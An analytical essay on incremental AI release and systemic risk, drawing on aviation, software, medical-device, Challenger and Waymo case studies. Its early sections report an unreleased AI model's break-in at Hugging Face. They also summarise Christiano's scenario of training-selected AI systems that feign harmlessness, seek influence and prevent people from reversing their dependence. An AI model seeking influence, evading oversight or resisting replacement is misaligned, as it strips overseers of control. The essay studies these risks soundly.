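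According to Patel, a company that wants its model to build a successor safely has to solve all the problems of public release and others too. This argument is convincing for a model that misbehaves on its own, but less so for one that helps people do harm. A company can vet a few thousand employees but not millions of customers, one of whom may want a biological weapon. Patel replies that monitoring too weak to catch such a customer would also be too weak to catch a group of misbehaving AI agents. Even so, a company might reasonably consider the same monitoring adequate for its staff but not for the public.

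Public use may also reveal less about the riskier task than Patel hopes. He would let companies make their public models refuse advanced machine-learning research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them to catch up. Ninety days of public use would then include no examples of the work the model was about to begin. It could still reveal general faults, such as dishonesty or a habit of getting around restrictions.

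Some people inside AI companies have similar fears but reach the opposite conclusion. Mills reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful models. Some people in this debate would keep such models internal, perhaps giving outsiders limited access through products for science and business. Others would stop training new ones.

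People who want to keep powerful models inside the company assume that it can contain failures on its own computers, and that a single public failure could be catastrophic. Patel assumes that public failures will be limited and widely noticed, and that the worst failures will happen where an AI is building its successor. People who want to stop training don't trust either internal use or public release.

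There is already some evidence against relying on containment. Mills points out that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most alarming incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic has nevertheless paused the general release of new frontier models, so for now mostly its own staff and approved evaluators can see how the newest ones fail.

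Those evaluators can't always share what they learn. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but the redactions also prevent other developers from learning from Anthropic's mistakes.

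## The argument that small steps add up to lasting dependence

Some critics of incremental release think AI could do lasting harm even if every product works well. When one customer of the invoice assistant lays off its bookkeeper, it takes little risk, because it could hire another within a week if the assistant failed. If all 40,000 customers do the same, bookkeepers will find other work and students will stop training for the job. If the assistant then failed, 40,000 businesses would need bookkeepers at the same time, and there would be too few to hire.

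Each customer's decision was safe because plenty of bookkeepers were available to hire, but each decision slightly reduced their number. The possible loss can therefore grow even when the steps stay the same size, as it did for the developer that gained one percentage point of market share with every release.

### How calm makes the eventual loss larger

A run of good years makes people more willing to give up their backups. The best-known account of this, Minsky's *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), sorts borrowers by whether their income covers their debts. Suppose a firm earns $100,000 a year. If that covers both interest and repayments, the firm is using hedge finance. If it owes $1 million at 8 per cent, it can pay the $80,000 of interest but needs a new loan whenever the old one falls due, which is speculative finance. If the rate then rises to 12 per cent, the firm moves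 into Ponzi finance, because it has to borrow or sell something just to pay the $120,000 of interest.

Minsky argues that long periods of prosperity move an economy from hedge finance towards speculative and Ponzi finance, so a stable system becomes unstable without any outside shock. Eventually many firms run short of cash at the same time and try to sell their assets, which makes prices collapse.

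Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested the idea on 60 countries, using up to 211 years of stock prices and records of 259 banking crises. Long periods of unusually low volatility (how much share prices moved) predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not. The effect was strongest when the calm had lasted five years. In more recent data from a few dozen countries, lending and banks' leverage rose after calm periods. Investors can't observe underlying risk directly, so they judge it partly from recent prices.

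Careful people can make the same mistake. Suppose a large customer of the invoice assistant accepts an expected loss of up to $1,000 a month from unchecked payments. If one dollar in 1,000 is misdirected, the customer can leave $1 million a month unchecked. If the error rate falls to one in 100,000, it can leave $100 million unchecked. The expected loss is the same, but a bad update that misdirects one working day's unchecked payments would now cost about $5 million instead of $50,000.

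The comparison with finance is imperfect because an AI product with few errors may really have become safer, whereas calm prices don't make a loan any safer. The customer's rule fails only for the kinds of error that don't appear in the customer's records.

### Automated systems that fail together

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) worries that relying on AI to pursue easily measured goals could slowly end in disaster. People would come to need AI even to check the measures, and there might never be a clear moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

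He also describes a sudden failure:

1. Training selects AI systems that perform well. A system that seeks influence for itself may pass, because good performance is a way to gain influence.
2. Such systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its investors' money and disappears.
3. People understand the danger in general but can't tell how large it is. Prevention is expensive, so they wait for a clearer warning.
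4. AI takes over more work, until people could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave well.
5. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few systems fail. Their failure puts others in conditions unlike any they trained on, and those fail too.

Small failures provide a warning at the second step, but Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". This directly challenges incremental release, because developers remove the warning when they succeed in fixing faults. How much this matters depends on whether the fixes removed the underlying cause or, as with Wentworth's error dashboard, only the visible signs.

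Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, though he finds it very plausible that it would by default. Part of the argument holds even without such systems, because ordinary software can also break down in unfamiliar conditions. Recovery would be easier in that case, however, because broken software does not resist replacement.

In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), he explained why people might be unable to turn back. Once they had delegated work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AI could stop them from trying. The first obstacle doesn't require the AI to resist, and the customers without bookkeepers already face a small version of it.

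### Losing influence while everything works

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seeking power. In its account, economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate.

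As AI improves, firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. Workers receive a smaller share of the economy's income, and governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits. They then have less reason to listen to citizens, much like governments funded by oil. Companies that have grown rich from AI use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

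Remedies can also make people more dependent. A government that supports everyone who has lost a job gains power over people whose work it no longer needs.

Nothing has to malfunction at any of these steps, so a developer could fix every fault and still get no warning of the growing dependence. Falling wages would alarm people, but they might come very late. If workers' share of GDP started at 60 per cent and dropped by one percentage point a year while the economy grew by 5 per cent a year, total wages would keep rising for 39 years. By then the workers' share would be only 21 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified model in which wages also rise before they collapse. They therefore suggest tracking other figures, such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

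### Harms that build up until a trigger

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. In the decisive kind, a single abrupt event causes it, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it might once have survived.

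Her example is set in 2040. Fake media have made people distrustful, criminals break into networks through household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. Disinformation makes it harder to restore order, while AI systems in hospitals and communications start to fail. Governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

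In this scenario, small failures give plenty of warning before the attack. But a privacy regulator sees the surveillance, a bank regulator sees the unstable markets, and each may think its own problem is manageable. Kasirzadeh wants the regulators to share data on how the harms combine, though she acknowledges that researchers still have to work out which signals would show that a threshold is near.

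Regulators may also miss this dependence. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but that number doesn't measure how many people would be stuck if the model stopped working. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, which Kasirzadeh co-wrote, warns that this threshold could overlook smaller systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure.

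Kasirzadeh's argument is weakest where it claims the damage would be permanent. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more connected, as Covid-19 showed. That explains why a crisis would spread, but it doesn't explain why nobody could rebuild afterwards, and the world economy did recover from the pandemic. Her argument better supports a weaker claim she also mentions, that accumulated harms could cause a catastrophe of some kind. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that philosophers should consider more ways an existential threat could arise.

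### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks both describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects AI to provoke political movements, counter-movements and serious conflict, perhaps before very powerful systems arrive. These could stop the slide or cause a different disaster.

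This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes on AI, limits on its use and stronger democratic institutions, but warn that countries that restrict AI may fall behind those that don't. Still, neither paper says much about what would happen if the opposition won, as it eventually did with leaded petrol.

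Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object more narrowly in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing work to AI is not permanent disempowerment if people can still overrule the AI, replace it or change the institutions that use it. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss must explain why all three remedies would stop working. The businesses without bookkeepers, for example, might have a terrible year and then train some.

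### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will have time to adapt, because a new model can appear overnight but changes little until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

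They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulation and experiences like this make hospitals cautious. Governments can also respond when a new danger appears. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply.

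Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures and recover from them. They oppose drastic restrictions based on fear of superintelligent AI. Narayanan writes "We have work to do but we're on track" about preparation for catastrophic risks in his talk slides, *AI as Normal Technology*.

Their usage figures are more than two years old, and AI agents can now finish far longer tasks alone. Even if adoption stays slow, people may not use the extra time to act. Gradual disempowerment is also slow, and Danielsson and colleagues found that several years of calm were more dangerous than one. The Flash Crash was unusually easy to learn from because everyone saw it and prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon. A shortage of bookkeepers would develop without any such event.

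Critics dispute the inference that AI will pose only ordinary risks because it is adopted slowly. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but thinks a gradual start doesn't show that AI will remain like earlier technologies. The writer suspects their policies may be right for the opposite reason, which is that AI is not normal and Western countries can't safely slow their defences while their adversaries get better at attacking.

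Kapoor and Narayanan answered another critic in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). The critic agreed that AI's economic effects so far looked normal, but feared cyberattacks and biological weapons and wanted governments to be able to restrict what companies release. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the downsides of such powers, propose ways to build resilience without them, and discuss why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. "Getting our policy act together is hard, but important," they write, in a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2026). That reluctance is a serious problem for their position, which depends on someone using the available time to adapt.

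Narayanan's slides also recommend promoting the spread of AI. Wider use gives people practice in handling AI failures, but it also increases the damage that a failure shared by many users could do. A hospital would be wise to prove that its staff can work without the AI before expanding the AI's use.

### What would count against each argument

Suppose a city has automated 100 services and has enough staff to run any five by hand. Each service has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, more than five services fail on the same day about once in five years. If they all share one cause, all 100 fail together about once every 100 days. Even then, the city recovers if the services are back by morning. The disaster Christiano describes happens only if the services fail together and people can't restore them.

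The other arguments combine correlation and irreversibility differently:

| Argument | Does it need irreversible harm? | Does it need correlation? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky's hypothesis, applied to AI | No | Only for a crisis across the whole system | After years of few errors, users still check the AI's work and keep backups |
| Christiano's correlated automation failure | Yes | Yes | In major crises, automated systems fail at different times and staff take over |
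| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, but as a slow drift of the economy, state and culture in the same direction | Citizens keep their political power where AI does most of the work |
| Accumulative existential risk (Kasirzadeh) | Yes | Yes, because harm in one sector causes harm in others | Crises stay within one sector, which recovers fully before the next |
| Resilience (Narayanan and Kapoor) | No, it needs most harm to be reversible | No, it needs shared failures to be survivable | AI spreads through dangerous work before safeguards do, or the same failures recur and nobody acts |

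Researchers could look for some of these observations now, by measuring how often people check an AI's work or by running drills without it. Gradual disempowerment is harder to test, because no government yet gets most of its revenue from AI profits. Oil states are the closest comparison, and they don't all fit the theory. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily.

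## Gradual release in aviation, medicine and software

Much of the dispute over small failures is about how people will respond to them. Aviation, medicine and software have decades of experience with this. Small steps sometimes exposed faults while they were still easy to fix, but in other cases a long run of acceptable steps ended in disaster.

### How airlines learned from crashes

*Airline Safety* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that airlines had about one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 they had one for every 13.7 million, a risk nearly forty times lower.

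International rules dating from 1951 require governments to investigate airline accidents to prevent future ones rather than assign blame. Regulators can then require every airline to make the same change, so an investigation in one country can make flights safer in another.

To learn from an early failure, investigators have to find its cause. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up near Elba and killed all 35 people on board. Engineers didn't know why, so they made dozens of changes that might help, and flights resumed in March. Two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. Britain then grounded the aircraft, and investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal split. Repeated flights had weakened the cabin, a fault that none of the earlier changes had fixed.

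Airlines also had to learn to share reports of their near misses. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system where any American pilot could report such events.

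Crash investigations were not the only reason deaths fell, since engines, radar and pilot training also improved in the same decades. The Comet and TWA cases still show how investigations help. A crash kills the people on board, but the industry survives and has time to learn from it because most aircraft keep flying safely in the meantime.

### Trying software on a few machines first

Software companies have a strong reason to be careful with updates, because updates can cause outages. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers thousands of the company's outages between 2010 and 2017. New software triggered 37 per cent of them and new configuration settings another 31 per cent, while hardware triggered 2 per cent.

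Many companies therefore try an update on a small share of machines first. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook on reliability, gives the example of a faulty update that makes 20 per cent of requests fail. If the update handles 5 per cent of traffic, the overall failure rate is 1 per cent. Assuming engineers take as long to notice and withdraw the update as they would after a full release, the trial prevents 95 per cent of the failures.

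A 1 per cent failure rate is easy to overlook, so Google recommends comparing the trial machines with the others instead of watching the overall failure rate. The trial must also resemble normal use, because an update that slows down only under heavy load will look fine if it is tested at three in the morning, when traffic is low.

Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, describe how Microsoft does this with Office. An update goes to a few hundred volunteers on the staff, then to other employees, then to outside volunteers, and finally to the public. At each stage, Microsoft gives some users the new version and others the old one at random. To detect a proportional change Δ in a measure such as the crash rate, each group needs about

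n = 16σ² / (Δμ)²

users, where μ is the measure's average and σ its standard deviation. If a fault normally affects a small share p of users, σ² is roughly p, so detecting a doubling takes about 16/p users in each group. That is 1,600 users for a fault that affects one person in 100, but 16 million for one that affects one in a million. Staged release is therefore much better at catching common faults than rare ones.

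Over several months in 2018, 35 per cent of trials of Office updates among employees produced a significant change in a basic measure such as crashes or loading time. Of those trials, 79 per cent did so within three days. Not all of these changes were faults. Xia and colleagues counted a change as significant if chance would produce it less than 1 per cent of the time, so a harmless update checked on ten unrelated measures would show at least one significant change about 10 per cent of the time.

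They also predicted that a second week of testing would reveal a problem in only another 3 per cent of trials. But they assumed that the effects seen in the first week would continue unchanged, so their prediction leaves out faults that first appear in the second week. About 30 per cent of trials among outside users also changed a basic measure, mostly by less than 10 per cent, and changes of that size would have been hard to detect in the smaller staff trials.

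Trials can also correct the impression developers get from user feedback. When Microsoft made Word on Android open documents in a new view, most volunteers who commented loved it. Microsoft redesigned the feature after measurements showed that it helped people who edited documents, but that the roughly 70 per cent of users who only read them used the app less.

The best results come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that watches hundreds of updates a day and stops any that seem to be causing trouble. In eight months of updates to the software that runs customers' virtual machines, it caught 155 critical failures early, and no bad update caused a major outage. About one alarm in 13 was false. By the rule of three, 155 catches without a miss are still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 2 per cent.

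Some faults take longer to appear. In one example, the first signs came more than 32 hours after the update. The system therefore checks closely for an hour and then keeps looking for slower faults for 30 days.

Other companies expect smaller benefits. According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that trial releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users notice.

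### The CrowdStrike outage

The security company CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that small files describing new methods of attack went out to customers much faster, without these stages. The company treated these files as configuration data rather than code.

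In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of its security software in which one part required 21 inputs but another supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why nobody noticed. In the tests, and in the files CrowdStrike sent out in March and April, the 21st entry was a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never tried to read the missing input. On 19 July a new file caused the software to try to read it, and Windows crashed.

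CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services. Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand. About 99 per cent of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software were back online ten days later.

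This fault caused no smaller failures before the outage. Earlier files of the same type had worked as expected, and CrowdStrike cited their success as one reason to trust the new one. But anyone who compared the two numbers could have found the fault, and CrowdStrike developed an automatic check for it on the day of the outage.

Staged release would have worked well here because the crashes came almost immediately. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in 1,000 of the affected computers, about 8,500 would have crashed and the company could have stopped there. It has since introduced staged release for these files.

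A fault is harder to catch if it appears only under specific conditions. Willison (2025) quotes Google's account of an outage in its cloud service in June 2025. Google had introduced faulty code on 29 May, one region at a time, but nothing made that code run. On 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields, which Google's systems copied around the world within seconds, and the code failed everywhere. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) compares the rollout to planting land mines region by region. Each region without problems made the next step look safer, even though the faulty code had never been tested.

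Other companies were slow to learn from CrowdStrike. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, also released its software gradually but sent configuration changes to its whole network almost at once. Sixteen months after the CrowdStrike outage, one of these changes disrupted its traffic for more than two hours. Less than three weeks later, another affected about 28 per cent of the applications behind its network for 25 minutes, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches "Code Orange"* (2026).

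Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages. It also found that an outage could disable the tools its engineers needed to fix it, because those tools ran on its own network. It set up backup access for 18 important services, and in April 2026 more than 200 employees practised using it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. In March 2017, it approved the 737 MAX, the 12th derivative, by amending the existing certificate. Amending a certificate saves the manufacturer from proving everything again, which is reasonable for parts that stay the same. But the MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

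MCAS then became more powerful during development. It began as a small addition to a familiar aircraft and could move the horizontal stabiliser, the surface on the tail that tilts the nose up or down, by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could act again after the pilots had corrected it. By the time the MAX carried passengers, one faulty sensor reading could make MCAS repeatedly move the stabiliser against the pilots' corrections. Gates (2019) reported in *Flawed Analysis, Failed Oversight* that the safety analysis Boeing gave the FAA still contained the 0.6-degree figure.

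MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the airflow. The MAX flew passengers for 17 months before this led to a crash, but there was a clear warning the day before. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit saw the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser's motor, which let them land safely. In the maintenance log, the captain reported several warnings from the flight but not that the crew had cut power to the motor.

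The next day, 29 October 2018, a different crew flew the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. As in 1974, one crew had survived the problem and the next crew didn't know how they had done it, even though this time both crews worked for the same airline.

After the first crash, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself, while Boeing worked on a change to the software. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators grounded the fleet within days.

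Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX followed the rules. In their report, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as evidence that the rules were flawed. A review that focuses mainly on what has changed can miss that a change has made an old assumption wrong. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and stop an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, but it had kept MCAS, the software that could cause such a movement, out of their manuals.

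### Metal hips and the equivalence chain

In the United States, a company can sell many medical devices without a clinical trial by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to devices already cleared for sale. This route, known as 510(k), assumes that a small change to an acceptable device produces another acceptable device.

Small changes can add up. Suppose a regulator lets each new hip joint design wear out 5 per cent faster than the one before. After 20 generations, the joint could wear out 2.7 times as fast as the original, although no single comparison looked alarming.

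*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced such a family tree for the ASR, a hip implant in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup, and found 95 different devices. A 2018 Shoulder Arthritis piece of the same title reproduces the paper's warning that many such ancestors had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that surgeons had stopped using some of them because of poor results. The ASR's maker therefore had to show that the implant resembled earlier devices, but not that those devices worked.

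The implant shed metal particles that could damage the tissue around it. The maker recalled it in August 2010, after selling about 93,000 worldwide. British data showed that 12 to 13 per cent of patients needed another operation within five years.

A warning had appeared years earlier in Australia, where a national registry records hip replacements and repeat operations. RAPS, an association of specialists in medical regulation, quotes Ardaugh and colleagues' finding that the high failure rate became evident in the registry after nine months and then got much worse. The United States had no comparable national registry. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to run follow-up studies only on 6 May 2011, more than eight months after the recall.

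Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem. If 4 per cent of ordinary hips and 13 per cent of ASR hips need another operation within five years, about 150 patients in each group would probably be enough, according to the formula Microsoft uses for Office. But trials of long-lasting products take much longer than trials of office software. The full result of this one would take five years, during which surgeons would have to use older implants and some patients might lose the benefit of a better one.

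A hip implant is also very hard to withdraw. A recall stops surgeons from using more of them, but each existing patient needs regular checks and perhaps major surgery. Infection Control Today reports that a company can still use a voluntarily recalled device to show that a new one is equivalent, provided that the FDA did not order the recalled device's removal and no court found its labelling misleading.

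Rita Redberg, the study's senior author, wants high-risk devices to go through randomised trials. In a release from UCSF (2013), she points out that even the FDA's stricter approval route doesn't always require them.

### Challenger

The space shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. The design did not allow for any gas damage to the O-rings. But in November 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers found that gas had eaten into one of them. The shuttle had returned safely, so they studied the damage, concluded that the seal had a safety margin, and kept flying. O-rings were damaged again on later flights, and the shuttle returned safely each time.

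On 28 January 1986, Challenger launched in unusually cold weather on the shuttle programme's 25th mission. A joint leaked just after liftoff, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers didn't knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. In her account, engineers repeated the same cycle over several years: they saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk, and launched. Each decision made the next one easier, because damage that had once surprised them was now within the range they had seen before. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

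The extent of the damage did not reliably show how much safety margin was left. When gas burned a third of the way through an O-ring, NASA claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The designers did not intend the beam to crack at all, so the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

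The records also contained a more specific warning about cold. According to the commission, O-rings had shown damage after all three launches below 61 degrees Fahrenheit, but after only 4 of the 21 launches at or above that temperature. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all three cold launches would be among the seven with damage would be about 1.7 per cent. The temperature at Challenger's launch was 36 degrees, 15 degrees colder than at any previous launch.

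The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53 degrees. But the discussion focused on flights with damage, some of them in warm weather, so the link with cold looked weak. Including the warm-weather flights without damage would have made the link much clearer. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

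The history of the Challenger disaster is evidence against the idea that small failures teach people to avoid large ones. The small failures were visible and had the same cause as the disaster, and experts had studied them carefully. Each joint even had a second O-ring as a backup, but the cold stiffened both.

### The cases under the five conditions

The disasters each broke several of the five conditions:

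| Case | Survivable? | Noticed in time? | Reversible? | Independent? | Acted on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline accidents | For the industry, not those on board | Often after a crash, and later through near misses | Regulators can ground or modify aircraft | Mostly, except for shared design faults | Usually, and regulators can compel it |
| Office and Azure trials | Yes | Usually within days | Yes | A small trial limits shared faults | Yes, often automatically |
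| CrowdStrike | Yes, at great cost | No | The file was, but many computers needed manual repair | No, one file reached all of them | Only afterwards |
| 737 MAX | No | Yes, but the next crew was not told enough | Regulators could ground the fleet | No, every plane had the same software | Too late |
| ASR hips | Usually, with more surgery | In Australia, within months | Only by surgery | No, patients shared a design | Slowly |
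| Challenger | No | Yes, repeatedly | Not after launch | No, cold affected both seals | No |

The main problem in most of these disasters was that nobody both understood the warning and had the power to order a stop. People had already seen the O-ring damage, the failing hips and the unwanted movements of the stabiliser. In the Azure trials a computer has the power to stop, and an unnecessary stop wastes a few hours. Grounding an aircraft costs its maker and its customers a lot of money, so people demand more evidence before they do it.

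### What chosen cases cannot prove

These cases are famous because of how they ended, so it is hard to learn from them how dangerous small steps are in general. Suppose 1,000 companies tolerate recurring small faults and 1,000 don't, and ten of the tolerant companies and one of the strict ones have a disaster. Someone who studies only the disasters will find tolerated faults at ten of the eleven companies. But they would find the same if tolerance made no difference and there were ten times as many tolerant companies as strict ones. To tell these situations apart, they would also have to count the companies that had no disaster.

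Nobody has made such a count for most of these practices. The FDA clears thousands of devices a year by the equivalence route, and one faulty hip implant doesn't show how many of the others are unsafe. The 737 had 11 derivatives before the MAX, and the MAX's failure is not good evidence that changing an old design is riskier than starting from scratch, since the Comet was an entirely new design and also had a fatal hidden fault.

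Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Engineers on a large project deal with hundreds of anomalies, most of which prove harmless. Stopping work for every one would have prevented the Challenger disaster, but the shuttle might hardly ever have flown. Vaughan's account explains how careful people came to accept a fatal risk, but it doesn't give a reliable way to identify the fatal anomaly in advance.

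The evidence from successful cases has problems too. Microsoft employees wrote the studies of its trials, and companies whose trials failed have less reason to publish. Azure's record is still better evidence than a single famous outage, because Li and colleagues include false alarms and updates that went well. But they had no comparable set of updates without the system, so they can't say how many of the 155 failures engineers would have caught anyway. Eight months is also too short to learn much about a disaster that might happen once in ten years.

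## The gradual rollout of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-measured case of companies releasing AI in steps. US regulators require companies to report crashes, and researchers can compare the crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities. Alphabet's Waymo has the longest driverless record. Its cars crash far less often than human drivers, but several of its most informative failures involved no crash.

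### How Waymo expanded

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and for years kept a person behind the wheel to take over when necessary. In 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs. By November 2026 it operated in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo starts each expansion with trials on closed courses, then tests in phases on public roads.

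Waymo's 2026 announcements describe the later steps. The cars first drive with a specialist on board. Then they carry passengers without one, starting with employees, then people on a waiting list, and finally anyone with the app. In Houston, more than 100,000 people from the waiting list took rides between February and August, when Waymo opened the service to everyone. The company repeats some of these steps for freeways and new car models.

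Waymo (2023) disclosed that its first million driverless miles included two collisions serious enough to report to the police. Its total driverless mileage reached 170.7 million by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. That six-month increase of about 60% is much smaller than the fivefold stages in the invoice example, but Waymo was also changing its software and adding cities, which makes the old miles less informative.

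### What the crash figures show

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to an estimate of how human drivers would have done over the same distance. Its figures to June 2026 imply these counts:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
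| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals account for chance in Waymo's own crashes but not for error in the human crash rates. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32 per cent of them are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

The human baseline covers everyone who drives a passenger car on ordinary streets in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or in old cars. Sober drivers in new cars would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. Insurance claims provide a partial check. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so better cars explain very little of the difference.

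Location matters more to how Waymo compares with human drivers, who have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco that Waymo serves, but only 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are fairly close, so its reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent, still a large improvement, in Los Angeles.

There isn't yet enough data to compare Waymo with human drivers on deaths. At the national death rate, there would have been about three deaths over this distance with human drivers, so even a record of none would be only borderline evidence that Waymo is safer. That rate also includes fast rural roads, where Waymo doesn't operate. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo's comparison counts this death because it includes crashes regardless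 of fault. This avoids arguments about blame but makes a small number of deaths very hard to interpret.

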